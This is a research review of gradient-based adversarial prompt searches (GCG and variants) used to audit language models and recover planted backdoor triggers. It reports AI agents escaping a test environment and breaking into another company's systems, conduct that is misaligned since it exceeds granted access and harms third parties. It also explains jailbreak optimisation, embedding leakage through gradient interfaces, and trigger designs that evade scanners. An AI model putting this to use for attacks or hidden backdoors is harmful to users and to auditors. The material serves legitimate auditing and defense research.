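Anyone with suitable hardware can compute gradients on an open-weight model, but outsiders can do so on a closed model only if the developer grants them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

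Outside investigators may get very little access, even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

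Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that limiting auditors to queries weakens an audit. The auditor must guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of gradient attacks. Some estimate the gradient from many queries, while others compute it on an open model and rely on the resulting input transferring to the closed one. With white-box access, the auditor could compute the gradient directly, attack the activations and fine-tune the model.

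Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. But they argue for gradients partly because gradient searches add variety, finding unintelligible prompts that a person or a language model would be very unlikely to write.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) regard black-box (query-only) access as the minimum an audit needs, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an audit needs deeper access.

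The access an audit needs seems to depend on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies by four language models and varied how much of each model the detector could see. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations scored 0.90, while one that also saw activations from a single layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. Adding more layers helped little. On kinds of lies that were not in its training data, a detector with full access and all the data scored only 0.67. More data cannot fully replace activations on this task, but an auditor may not need activations from every layer. They did not test access to gradients.

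### Security, cost and intermediate arrangements

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it could expose the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator with access to activations and gradients might be able to recover embeddings or even other weights.

An interface that returned the slopes GCG uses, e_b · ∇L, for the whole vocabulary could leak the model's embeddings. At each position, the list of slopes would be the full embedding table multiplied by one unknown vector, the gradient ∇L. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent lists would reveal the table up to a linear change of coordinates. A search over 20 positions produces 20 lists per step, so it could supply enough in about 205 steps.

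The auditor does not need those lists, because the developer's server could run the search and return only the best prompt and its loss. Casper and colleagues describe a general version of this arrangement as de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any white-box procedure through an interface but cannot copy the weights. In another version, the auditor develops a test on a mock model and then submits it to run on the real one. Designing an interface that is flexible and secure remains an open problem, because someone could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values.

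Auditors could also work on site in a secure room, as nuclear inspectors do, and sign confidentiality agreements like those used in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already trust employees with the same secrets, even though those employees may later join a competitor.

Fine-tuning a model on an auditor's own data needs less access than a gradient-based search does. Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box access, the level between black-box and white-box, because the developer's server can do the training without revealing the gradients. They classify access to gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom loss, as white-box.

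All these arrangements take up the developer's staff time, and longer audits can delay a release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week leaves little time to adapt a gradient search to an unfamiliar model, check that it works and repeat it.

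### Access under EU rules

The code also requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It does not explain what these terms mean in practice, but Charnock and colleagues interpret them as black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On that reading, a developer could follow best practice without letting any outsider compute a gradient.

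Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows it to request access through programming interfaces or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. This wording is broad enough to cover an interface that computes gradients, but the Commission would have to request gradients explicitly because the article does not mention them.

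## How accurate is the gradient as a guide, and where does the search get stuck?

An evaluator who has access to gradients can still miss a harmful input. The gradient estimates the effect of very small changes, but a token swap is a much larger change, and its effect often depends on the other tokens in the prompt. A search that makes one swap at a time can also stop at a local optimum.

### Long jumps between tokens

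The gradient's straight-line estimate can be quite accurate inside a model. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested such an estimate by shrinking the activations of a single token at a single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and measuring how much less likely the model became to give its answer to a maths problem. Among the activations with the largest effects, the median effect was within about 10% of the gradient's prediction. Unlike shrinking, which keeps a vector's direction, a token swap replaces the embedding with one that may point in a very different direction.

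The gradient's estimate is less reliable for swaps, so methods such as GCG compute the exact loss for a shortlist of them. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) called the estimate imperfect, and *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) described the gradient as "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap.

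Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, looked for where in the model the gradient loses accuracy. They took prompts that GCG had found for Llama-2-7B-Chat, replaced some of the optimised tokens at random, and recorded the activations and the loss. They then calculated how strongly the loss correlated with the estimate that the original gradient gave for the new activations. After the 14th layer, the correlation was above 0.8. In the middle layer, the estimate was also good at the last token of the input, but it was very weak at the positions of the optimised tokens, which are the ones the search changes.

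Altering the gradient can make it a better guide to large changes, such as token swaps, even though it then mispredicts the effect of tiny ones. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a copy of its input, so the gradient flows back by two routes, one through the block's computation and one through the copy. Li and colleagues found that the gradients from the two routes pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks, and that changes to tokens affected the loss mainly through the copy. When they halved the gradient that came through the block's computation, the share of searches that produced the exact target text rose from 54% to 72%.

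### Direction and step size

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, trace part of the error to the way GCG ranks tokens. Let d be the difference between a new token's embedding and the current one. GCG's predicted fall in the loss is the dot product

−∇L · d = ‖∇L‖ · ‖d‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between d and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A token can rank highly because it lies in the right direction, which makes cos θ close to 1, or just because it is far away, which makes ‖d‖ large. The ranking does not distinguish the two.

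Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, x and y, the current token is at (0, 0), and the loss is −x + 0.1y². At the current token, the loss falls fastest in the x direction, with a slope of −1. One candidate is at (2, 6) and another at (1.5, 0.5).

| | Token at (2, 6) | Token at (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the current token | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| cos θ | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Predicted change in loss | −2.0 | −1.5 |
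| Actual change in loss | +1.6 | −1.475 |

GCG ranks the first token higher, although most of the jump to it is perpendicular to the gradient, a direction in which the slope is zero and the loss curves upwards. GCG would then waste an exact test of the loss on rejecting this token. GlitchMiner restricts the search to nearby tokens, which limits the length of the jump but not its angle to the gradient.

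### How often do highly ranked swaps help?

*ADAPT* measured the quality of the ranking on a task with no refusals or target text. It searched for prompts that strongly activate sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations that often corresponds to one concept. A prompt's score is the feature's activation, so higher is better, and each feature's reference value is its highest activation on a large collection of ordinary text.

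For 50 features, the researchers returned to prompts that GCG had passed through in its most and least successful runs. At each prompt, they tried 64 swaps drawn from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and 64 drawn from tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability at that position. They then checked where the helpful swaps ranked by gradient.

Among the candidates the gradient shortlisted, token swaps near the bottom of the ranking were nearly as likely to help as those near the top, but the top-ranked swaps produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. In a hypothetical ranking where one swap in each quarter helps, and the gains from top to bottom are 8, 1, 1 and 1, the top quarter supplies 8/11 of the total gain.

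The even spread applies only within the shortlist, which covers about 0.4% of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the helpful tokens ranked well than badly. The gradient can therefore separate promising parts of the vocabulary from unpromising ones, but it is poor at ordering the tokens within a promising part.

Many of the helpful swaps that Gemma proposed were at the top of the gradient's ranking, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom. A search that tests only the swaps the gradient ranks highest would almost never try these.

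### Tokens that work only in combination

The gradient at one position estimates the effect of changing that token while all the others stay the same. Suppose a prompt has a loss of 2, and replacing either its first or its second token raises the loss to 3, but replacing both lowers it to 0. Adding the separate effects predicts that the loss will rise by 2, but it actually falls by 2. A search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements gets stuck at a loss of 2.

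GCG can accept a swap that raises the loss, so it can in principle cross such a barrier, but it will usually find another swap that raises the loss less. If it does make the first of the two swaps, it still has to test the second at the next step. With 512 tests drawn from a shortlist of 5,120 swaps, the chance of testing a particular one is about 10%. Testing every pair of swaps would avoid the problem, but a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 32,000 give about 195 billion pairs.

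*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) gives some evidence that tokens in optimised prompts depend on one another. The paper compared ordinary prompts with garbled ones that an optimiser had built to have the same effect on a model. Replacing one token at a time with a marker for an unknown token generally changed the model's output more for the garbled prompts than for the ordinary ones, although the researchers had suspected that only a few of the garbled tokens mattered. This result is consistent with strong interactions between tokens but does not prove them, because each token could also have a large effect of its own.

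GCG can also get stuck in a loop. If it makes a swap that raises the loss, the best option at the next step may be to undo it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG to find the responses that a reward model, which scores answers for use in training, rates highest or lowest. The original algorithm was prone to such loops on sequences of two to five tokens. Loops are more likely on short sequences because there are fewer swaps to choose from. With GCG's standard settings, if the reverse swap is on the shortlist, the chance of testing it is about 63% for a two-token sequence and 10% for a 20-token sequence.

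### The starting point and the path

GCG draws its test swaps at random, so two runs from the same prompt can take different paths. *ADAPT* measured the effect on 50 features from Gemma's last three layers, chosen to include more of the difficult ones. For each feature, GCG ran three times from a fluent prompt written by the model and three times from a string of random tokens. Runs with the same start ended at activations that differed by a median of 0.20 of the reference activation. For a feature with a reference activation of 50, that is a gap of 10, such as between 30 and 40.

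The fluent start led to a higher best activation than the random one in 62% of configurations. The researchers chose these two prompts because they had the best and worst average results among six starting prompts in an earlier test. The result is good evidence that the starting point matters, but weaker evidence that fluency explains the difference, because the comparison used only one prompt of each kind.

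Li and colleagues found much larger differences when they searched for a single string that would work on many harmful requests. They ran GCG ten times on the same ten requests and tested each resulting string on 510 others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate averaged 26.7% but ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it ranged from 34.5% to 92.2%. These searches tested only 20 swaps per step, and a search with the usual 512 might vary less. Even so, an evaluator who ran this search once could have concluded that Llama-2-7B-Chat was almost immune or that it failed on more than half of requests.

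In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, 100,000 restarts ended at very similar error scores, but an evaluator of a language model can't assume that one run is typical. The best of several runs gives the tightest lower bound on the model's worst behaviour, while a fair comparison of search methods needs the average across runs. Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark therefore runs each method with three random seeds on each of 15 requests.

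A test in *Claudini* shows how far from a good solution a search can stop. Each search had to find 15 input tokens that would make a model produce a random sequence of 10 tokens. A good solution is known, because the input has room for the target sequence and a short instruction to repeat it. The strongest published method, with its original settings, ended with an average loss of 4.02 on Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-5.5, which *Claudini* used as an automated researcher, found this shortcut and started its searches from inputs that already contained the target, which gave an average loss of 0.04. The published methods could have reached the same inputs by swapping one token at a time, but from a random start they had no clear slope in the loss to follow.

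### Which remedies reduce the loss?

*Claudini* also used this task to compare 33 published methods. The researchers ran each method on new random targets, using five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and allowed every method the same computation, about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per target. They removed components specific to jailbreaking, such as judges and penalties for refusals, so the results reflect how well each method optimises, not how often it produces harmful answers. They tuned the settings of the better methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 trials per method. The table gives the average loss for GCG and for methods designed to fix one of its weaknesses.

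| Method | Change | Original settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG | Alters the gradient, as Li and colleagues proposed | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | Averages the gradient over recent steps | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| TAO | Ranks tokens by direction before step size | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| MC-GCG | Combines several good swaps | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| ACG | Changes several tokens at once | 6.43 | Not reported |
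| T-GCG | Uses annealing | 9.95 | Not reported |
| BEAST | Takes tokens that a language model proposes | 13.58 | Not reported |

With the original settings, TAO's ranking was clearly better than GCG's, which supports Xu and colleagues' diagnosis. After tuning, GCG did slightly better than TAO. The diagnosis may still be correct, but on this task an evaluator could gain as much by tuning GCG as by changing how it ranks tokens.

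The two methods that improve the gradient itself, I-GCG and MAC, had the lowest losses after tuning. Much of I-GCG's advantage came from Qwen-2.5-7B, the model used for tuning. On the other four models, its average loss was 2.58, compared with 2.75 for GCG and 2.33 for MAC. Averaging the gradient over steps probably helps because it changes a good deal from one prompt to the next, and some of the errors cancel out.

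All these methods stopped well short of what was possible. The best search methods an AI agent designed during the same project had an average loss of 1.85. On Llama-2-7B, however, the two best of them averaged 4.17 and 4.49, worse than the 3.05 that tuned GCG reached.

### Restarts and populations

Restarting the search helps when a run had an unlucky starting point or path. But if a fixed budget is split among five runs, each gets only a fifth of the computation and may stop before it would have succeeded. In *Claudini*, two AI agents separately settled on the same search method, which optimises several inputs in parallel. One agent reduced the number of inputs from the usual 16 to 6 and the other to 8, which left more computation for each input.

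When the search stalls, a partial restart replaces a few tokens of the best prompt at random and keeps the rest, which takes less compute than a full restart. The evidence that this helps is weak. The agent added such a step several times after other improvements had run out. On the random-sequence task, its best version with the step reached a loss of 0.37 on the targets it had practised on, while its best version without the step, which had more tuning, reached 0.12. In another experiment, the agents developed attacks on an open-weight safety classifier. The best method with random replacement succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests, and the best method from a separate run without it succeeded on 75%, a difference of two requests.

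Searching with a population of several prompts protects against local optima only if the prompts stay different. In *ADAPT*'s comparison, six independent GCG runs found a higher activation than Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) on 63.2% of features. EPO kept six prompts too, but it selected them from a common pool, and they quickly became minor variations of one another. It also had to use part of its budget to find a fluent version of each prompt.

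ADAPT, the method that gives the paper its name, divides its prompts into three groups and protects the best prompts in each, so that one early success can't crowd out the others. It begins with a beam search that builds prompts from likely tokens. It then alternates between swaps from the gradient's shortlist and swaps the model proposes.

The researchers tested ADAPT on 486 features from six layers, chosen to range from rare to common and from narrow to broad. ADAPT found a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of them, and GCG rarely succeeded where ADAPT failed. GCG tested only 32 swaps per step for 50 steps, far fewer than in a typical jailbreak search, so ADAPT's advantage might shrink with more computation. ADAPT also combines several remedies, and this comparison does not measure how much each contributes.

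### Swaps proposed by a language model

A language model's predictions can turn up useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low, such as the punctuation in *ADAPT*'s test. BEAST uses no gradients and extends prompts only with tokens that the model assigns high probability. On Gemma's features, GCG beat BEAST 56.4% of the time, but the two often failed on different features. GCG did better in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. This may be because the effect of a token swap passes through more layers before it reaches a late feature, which can make the gradient's straight-line estimate less accurate.

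BEAST's average loss on *Claudini*'s random sequences was about three times GCG's. This is probably because features tend to respond to patterns in ordinary text, which a language model is good at proposing, while an input that forces a random sequence need not resemble ordinary text. Proposals from a language model are therefore most useful when the evaluator has reason to think that natural-looking text can trigger the behaviour.

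### Changing several tokens at once

Methods such as MC-GCG take the best single swaps from one step, combine them and test the combinations. The exact test is necessary because two swaps that each lower the loss may raise it together. Combining swaps can save steps, but it does not help in the earlier example, where each swap raises the loss on its own, because neither would be among the best single swaps. After tuning, MC-GCG's average loss was 3.20, almost the same as GCG's 3.26.

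Changing several tokens without first testing them one by one can cross such a barrier, but few random combinations are good. ACG, which changes several tokens at once, did worse than GCG with its original settings. Changing several tokens probably works best when the combination isn't random, for example when a language model rewrites a whole phrase.

### Annealing

Annealing lets a search sometimes accept a worse prompt, usually more often at the beginning than at the end. It is the most direct way to get past a barrier, but the amount of randomness has to match the barrier's height. In T-GCG, Tan and colleagues set the temperature for choosing the next prompt to 0.005 times the loss. At a loss of 2, the temperature is 0.01, and a candidate whose loss is 1 above the best in the batch is e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as likely to be chosen as the best one. The search can therefore cross very low barriers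 but has practically no chance of crossing one of height 1.

More randomness did not help in their test. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over ten runs.

| Search | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| T-GCG, temperature 0.005 × loss | 73.6% | 37.8% |
| T-GCG, temperature 0.01 × loss | 66.9% | 31.8% |

Doubling the temperature lowered both success rates. These searches ran for only 200 steps of 100 tests each, which may have been too short for the extra exploration to help. T-GCG's high loss in *Claudini* also suggests that, on a limited budget, accepting worse prompts hurts the search more than it helps.

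### Does a fluency penalty help?

*ADAPT* tested whether penalising improbable text would also guide GCG away from local optima, since a penalty discourages the garbled prompts where many searches end. It tried four penalty strengths, from 0.3 to 9, on the 50 features weighted towards difficult ones. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set, because they stopped the search from passing through unlikely text and did not help it find better paths.

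The fluency penalty also did not make GCG's prompts easier to understand. Three people, including one of the paper's authors, rated how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the pattern each feature detects, on a scale from 1 to 5. GCG's prompts received similar ratings with and without a penalty of strength 1. Prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.645), even though GCG was not optimizing for readability. ADAPT's prompts had the highest ratings. ADAPT does use a fluency penalty, but keeps it low at first and raises it later in the search, so that the early steps can still pass through garbled text.

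## Can gradients find a trigger hidden in a model?

A model has a backdoor if some condition in its input, called the trigger, switches on a behaviour that the model does not otherwise show. The trigger can be a password, a topic or a date. Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data, and researchers plant backdoors to test whether auditors can find them. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which several kinds of safety training left backdoors in place and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

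### Passwords and partial progress

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ passwords of k tokens. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, which allows 6.6 × 10¹⁰ two-token passwords and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ three-token ones. An evaluator who tested 1,000 prompts a second could try every one-token password in about four minutes, but would need two years to try every two-token password and more than 500,000 years to try every three-token one.

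A search can skip most of these tests if part of the password produces part of the effect. The table gives invented probabilities that each of two models will show a hidden behaviour.

| Prompt contains | All-or-nothing backdoor | Graded backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither token | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Only the first token | 0.1% | 2% |
| Only the second token | 0.1% | 3% |
| Both tokens | 99% | 99% |

With the graded backdoor, an evaluator can try every token in the first position, keep the best one, then do the same for the second position. This takes at most 512,000 tests, or less than nine minutes. With the all-or-nothing backdoor, the correct first token scores the same as all the others, so the evaluator cannot tell which one to keep.

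The gradient may not help find a hidden trigger. Suppose the trigger is a two-token password, detected by one neuron whose output is max(0, s − 1.5), where s is the number of correct tokens in place. When s is 0 or 1, the output and its slope are both 0, so the gradient-based estimate is the same for every replacement token. If the output is instead max(0, s − 0.5), the slope is still 0 when both tokens are wrong, but running the model with one correct token in place raises the output to 0.5. The slope there is 1, so the gradient can then point to the other token.

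*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when every trigger token is present. Attackers have a reason to prefer this design, because users are much less likely to set it off by accident. The design also gives a search no signal of progress when it has found only some of the tokens.

### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well gradient searches recover triggers in ten models with known backdoors. Three were versions of Gemma 2 2B that gave wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained a password of one, two or three tokens. A larger Gemma model did the same when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. One Llama 2 model produced a hostile phrase when it read news headlines from after mid-2023, and five others complied with harmful requests when given passwords of 5 to 11 tokens.

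The searches were given the hidden behaviour but not the triggers. For the models that gave wrong answers, for example, they looked for text that made wrong answers more likely. The table compares GCG with Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), the variant that also rewards fluent text. Each figure comes from about 50 of the texts that a method produced.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
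| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

With so few texts, the gap between 5.1% and 2.5% is only one or two successes, which is weak evidence that EPO is better. A result of 0 out of 50 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Still, both methods did badly on the one-token password, which an evaluator could have found by trying every token in the vocabulary. Graham and colleagues attribute the poor results on longer passwords to searching token by token when there is "no reward signal until the complete sequence appears".

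The audit trigger was different because many texts could set it off. Graham and colleagues suspect that it was hard to find because several tokens had to appear together before a text looked like an audit. The headlines were easier to find, since a single token was sometimes enough. EPO produced phrases about the war in Ukraine, AI chips and some topics absent from the backdoor's training data. On the models with the longest passwords, it sometimes got the harmful behaviour without the password by changing the question or task. These texts reveal a real weakness in the model but not the backdoor.

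Graham and colleagues then used a different score in EPO's search for the audit trigger. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations for examples of the trigger, and used EPO to search for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction. The resulting texts made the model underperform in nearly 100% of cases. This search probably succeeded because a probe's score can rise a little with each word that makes a text more like an audit.

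An auditor who does not know the trigger has no examples to train such a probe on. An auditor who only suspects that a model underperforms during audits could write some examples, but could also test the model on them directly, without a search. The probe is more useful for finding new variants of a trigger the auditor already knows.

Even a good internal target for the search may not control the model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Sparse autoencoder features almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, but these features did not necessarily cause the switch. An auditor who searches for text that activates such a feature must still check what the model writes in response.

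*ContextBench* also includes 205 sparse autoencoder features, and the task is to find fluent text that activates each one as strongly as possible. EPO produced higher activations than GPT-4o on 97.3% of features, although GPT-4o had a description of each feature and examples of text that activated it. EPO also beat the strongest examples from a large collection of ordinary text on 95.1% of features. For one feature, GPT-4o followed a misleading description, while the gradient searches revealed that the feature mostly responded to the number 1.

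In a third task, the methods rewrote one sentence of a short story to change the word a model would predict at the end. GPT-4o, which was given the desired word, did best. EPO sometimes found odd solutions. For example, when the score favoured "rash" as a description of a healthcare plan, EPO inserted a mention of shingles, which made the word likely in its medical sense.

The same algorithm did very well on features and failed completely on two-token passwords. A feature's activation usually rises with partial matches, so each step shows whether the search is getting closer. A gradient search's ability to find a trigger depends largely on whether some measurable quantity rises before the trigger is complete.

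### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition had already shown that finding text that produces a hidden behaviour is much easier than finding the trigger used in training. Maloyan and colleagues report that the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge trained a model to write 100 target texts, each in response to ten triggers. Competitors received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

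The winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model write the targets, but only 0.167 for overlap in wording with the planted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, so by this measure the search revealed almost nothing about the planted triggers.

The planted triggers were often not local optima. Competitors who started a search from a planted trigger could find nearby text that produced the target more reliably. The organisers tried to fix this for the final round. It then took more steps to improve on the triggers, but many were still not local optima, so a better optimiser would have moved further away from them.

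A strong search can often make even a clean model write a chosen text, so finding an input that does this is poor evidence of a backdoor. A useful control is to run the same search on a similar model known to be clean. If the search takes just as long to succeed on the clean model, its success on the suspect model is little evidence that someone planted a trigger.

### Finding triggers by comparing models

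In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest with a less specific target. They planted a different password in each of five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, so that each model would comply with any harmful request that ended with its password. Competitors had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores.

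The average score, summed over the five models, was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted passwords. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4. One competitor recovered one password exactly and all but the last character of another.

The top two entries relied mainly on comparing the models. All five had started from the same base model, and training on a password had changed the embeddings of its tokens. The winning team looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between models. For four of the models, this reduced about 32,000 candidates to between 33 and 62. Narrowing the list to 50 tokens would reduce the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to about 300 million. The team searched the remaining strings by repeatedly changing one token at random and keeping improvements.

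The winners also used gradients on two models that tended to refuse in the same words. They calculated which tokens would make that refusal less likely and limited the random search to the best 1,024. On one of these models, they found a string that shared no tokens with the planted password and lowered the score to −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the password. The third-place entry combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, and the GCG steps produced its largest improvements.

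Gradients were useful here because competitors were rewarded for harmful answers, and many strings besides the password could produce them. Even random strings lowered the first model's score from 2.8 to −0.5. Rando and colleagues point out that a real auditor is unlikely to have several versions of a model with different backdoors. Without them, it would be harder to compare embeddings, the method that actually led to the passwords.

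### Searching one token at a time

The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded a longer effort, TrojAI, which began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of tampering in a model's parameters. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to a trigger. The report calls inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

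Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also found that clean models can develop trigger-like weaknesses. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass. A search can find such a shortcut just as it can find a planted trigger, so its result may not show whether anyone tampered with the model.

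Trigger inversion is more manageable when a language model only has to choose from a few one-word answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" in models that sorted text into categories. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the phrase made it call negative reviews positive. The obvious way to look for the trigger is to add each token in the vocabulary to negative reviews and measure

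M = average of [p(negative) − p(positive)]

where a lower value means that the token pushes the model harder towards "positive". But words such as "effective" do this in any model because they are positive words. The planted word "seriously" came only 830th.

Li, Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty, C, which measures how closely a token's effect on the activations resembles the ordinary difference between negative and positive reviews. Positive words have a similar effect, while the trigger works differently. The table shows the effect of ranking tokens by M + 50C, where lower is better.

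| Token | M | C | M + 50C | Rank by M | Rank by M + 50C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.59 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 18.77 | 3 | 4,350 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.80 | 830 | 2 |

The search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding each of the other tokens to them, and repeats this until the score stops improving. With 58,000 English tokens to choose from, it tests about 6 million candidates of up to three tokens for each possible answer, instead of 2 × 10¹⁴. This works only because "seriously" has a measurable effect without the rest of the trigger phrase.

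The method, which used no gradients to choose tokens, was tested on ten versions of Qwen3-4B that sorted questions into seven topics. It recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens with one kind of poisoned data and all 30 with another. Universal Adversarial Triggers, a gradient method that ranks swaps as HotFlip does, recovered 8 and 0, and GBDA recovered none with either. Much of the difference came from the penalty in the method's score, because the same search without it recovered only 5 and 8.

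Li, Yang and colleagues also followed the gradient of the new score through embedding space. This version can detect that a model has a trigger, but it cannot recover the trigger itself. It identified 8 to 10 of every 10 models with a backdoor and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean ones. On a smaller model, it took 20 minutes, while the token search took more than 23 hours.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can use positive words as the trigger. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither version of the method detected any of the ten poisoned models. However, other positive words also set off the backdoor in these models. A typical one did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% in models with the original trigger. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, and Li, Yang and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work.

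### Backdoors that leak their triggers

Many planted backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger their designers chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger of several tokens, then tested them with random parts of the trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted ones could set off a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

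This imprecision gives a search partial progress to follow, but the vocabulary is still large. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft gets its candidates from the model itself. Models often memorise the examples that planted a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings, and looks for fragments that keep recurring. It then scores each fragment x, averaged over a few ordinary prompts, by

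L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to the fragment, meaning how much the model draws on the fragment when it processes the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. D is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely. A trigger tends to lower all three because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then switches to a narrow range of unusual outputs.

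The scanner tests the ten fragments with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough. It detected 36 of 41 models with the hostile phrase and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. In one of the insecure-code models, the text it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

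Bullwinkel and colleagues computed this score for each candidate but did not use its gradient. The scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples, and they tested it mainly on fixed strings. They also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses, which would remove the partial signal.

Some triggers are not strings. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), earlier researchers built backdoors whose triggers were spread over several turns of a conversation, and others that activated when someone fine-tuned the model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes that an AI agent's trigger could be a web page, a set of permissions or the name of a tool. A hidden instruction can also be stored in the agent's memory instead of its weights, and a search of the model alone would miss it.

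### Searching for the meaning of a trigger

When a trigger is a situation, such as the year being 2028, an auditor needs to find the idea rather than the exact words. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do this, assuming that the auditor already knows the hidden behaviour. They optimised vectors that produced the behaviour when added to the model's activations, then compared these vectors with sparse autoencoder features to see which concepts they resembled. The method revealed the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A vector can produce the behaviour without representing the trigger, because it can act on a later stage of the computation.

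*From Poisoned to Aware* uses gradients on the weights instead, with reinforcement learning that trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

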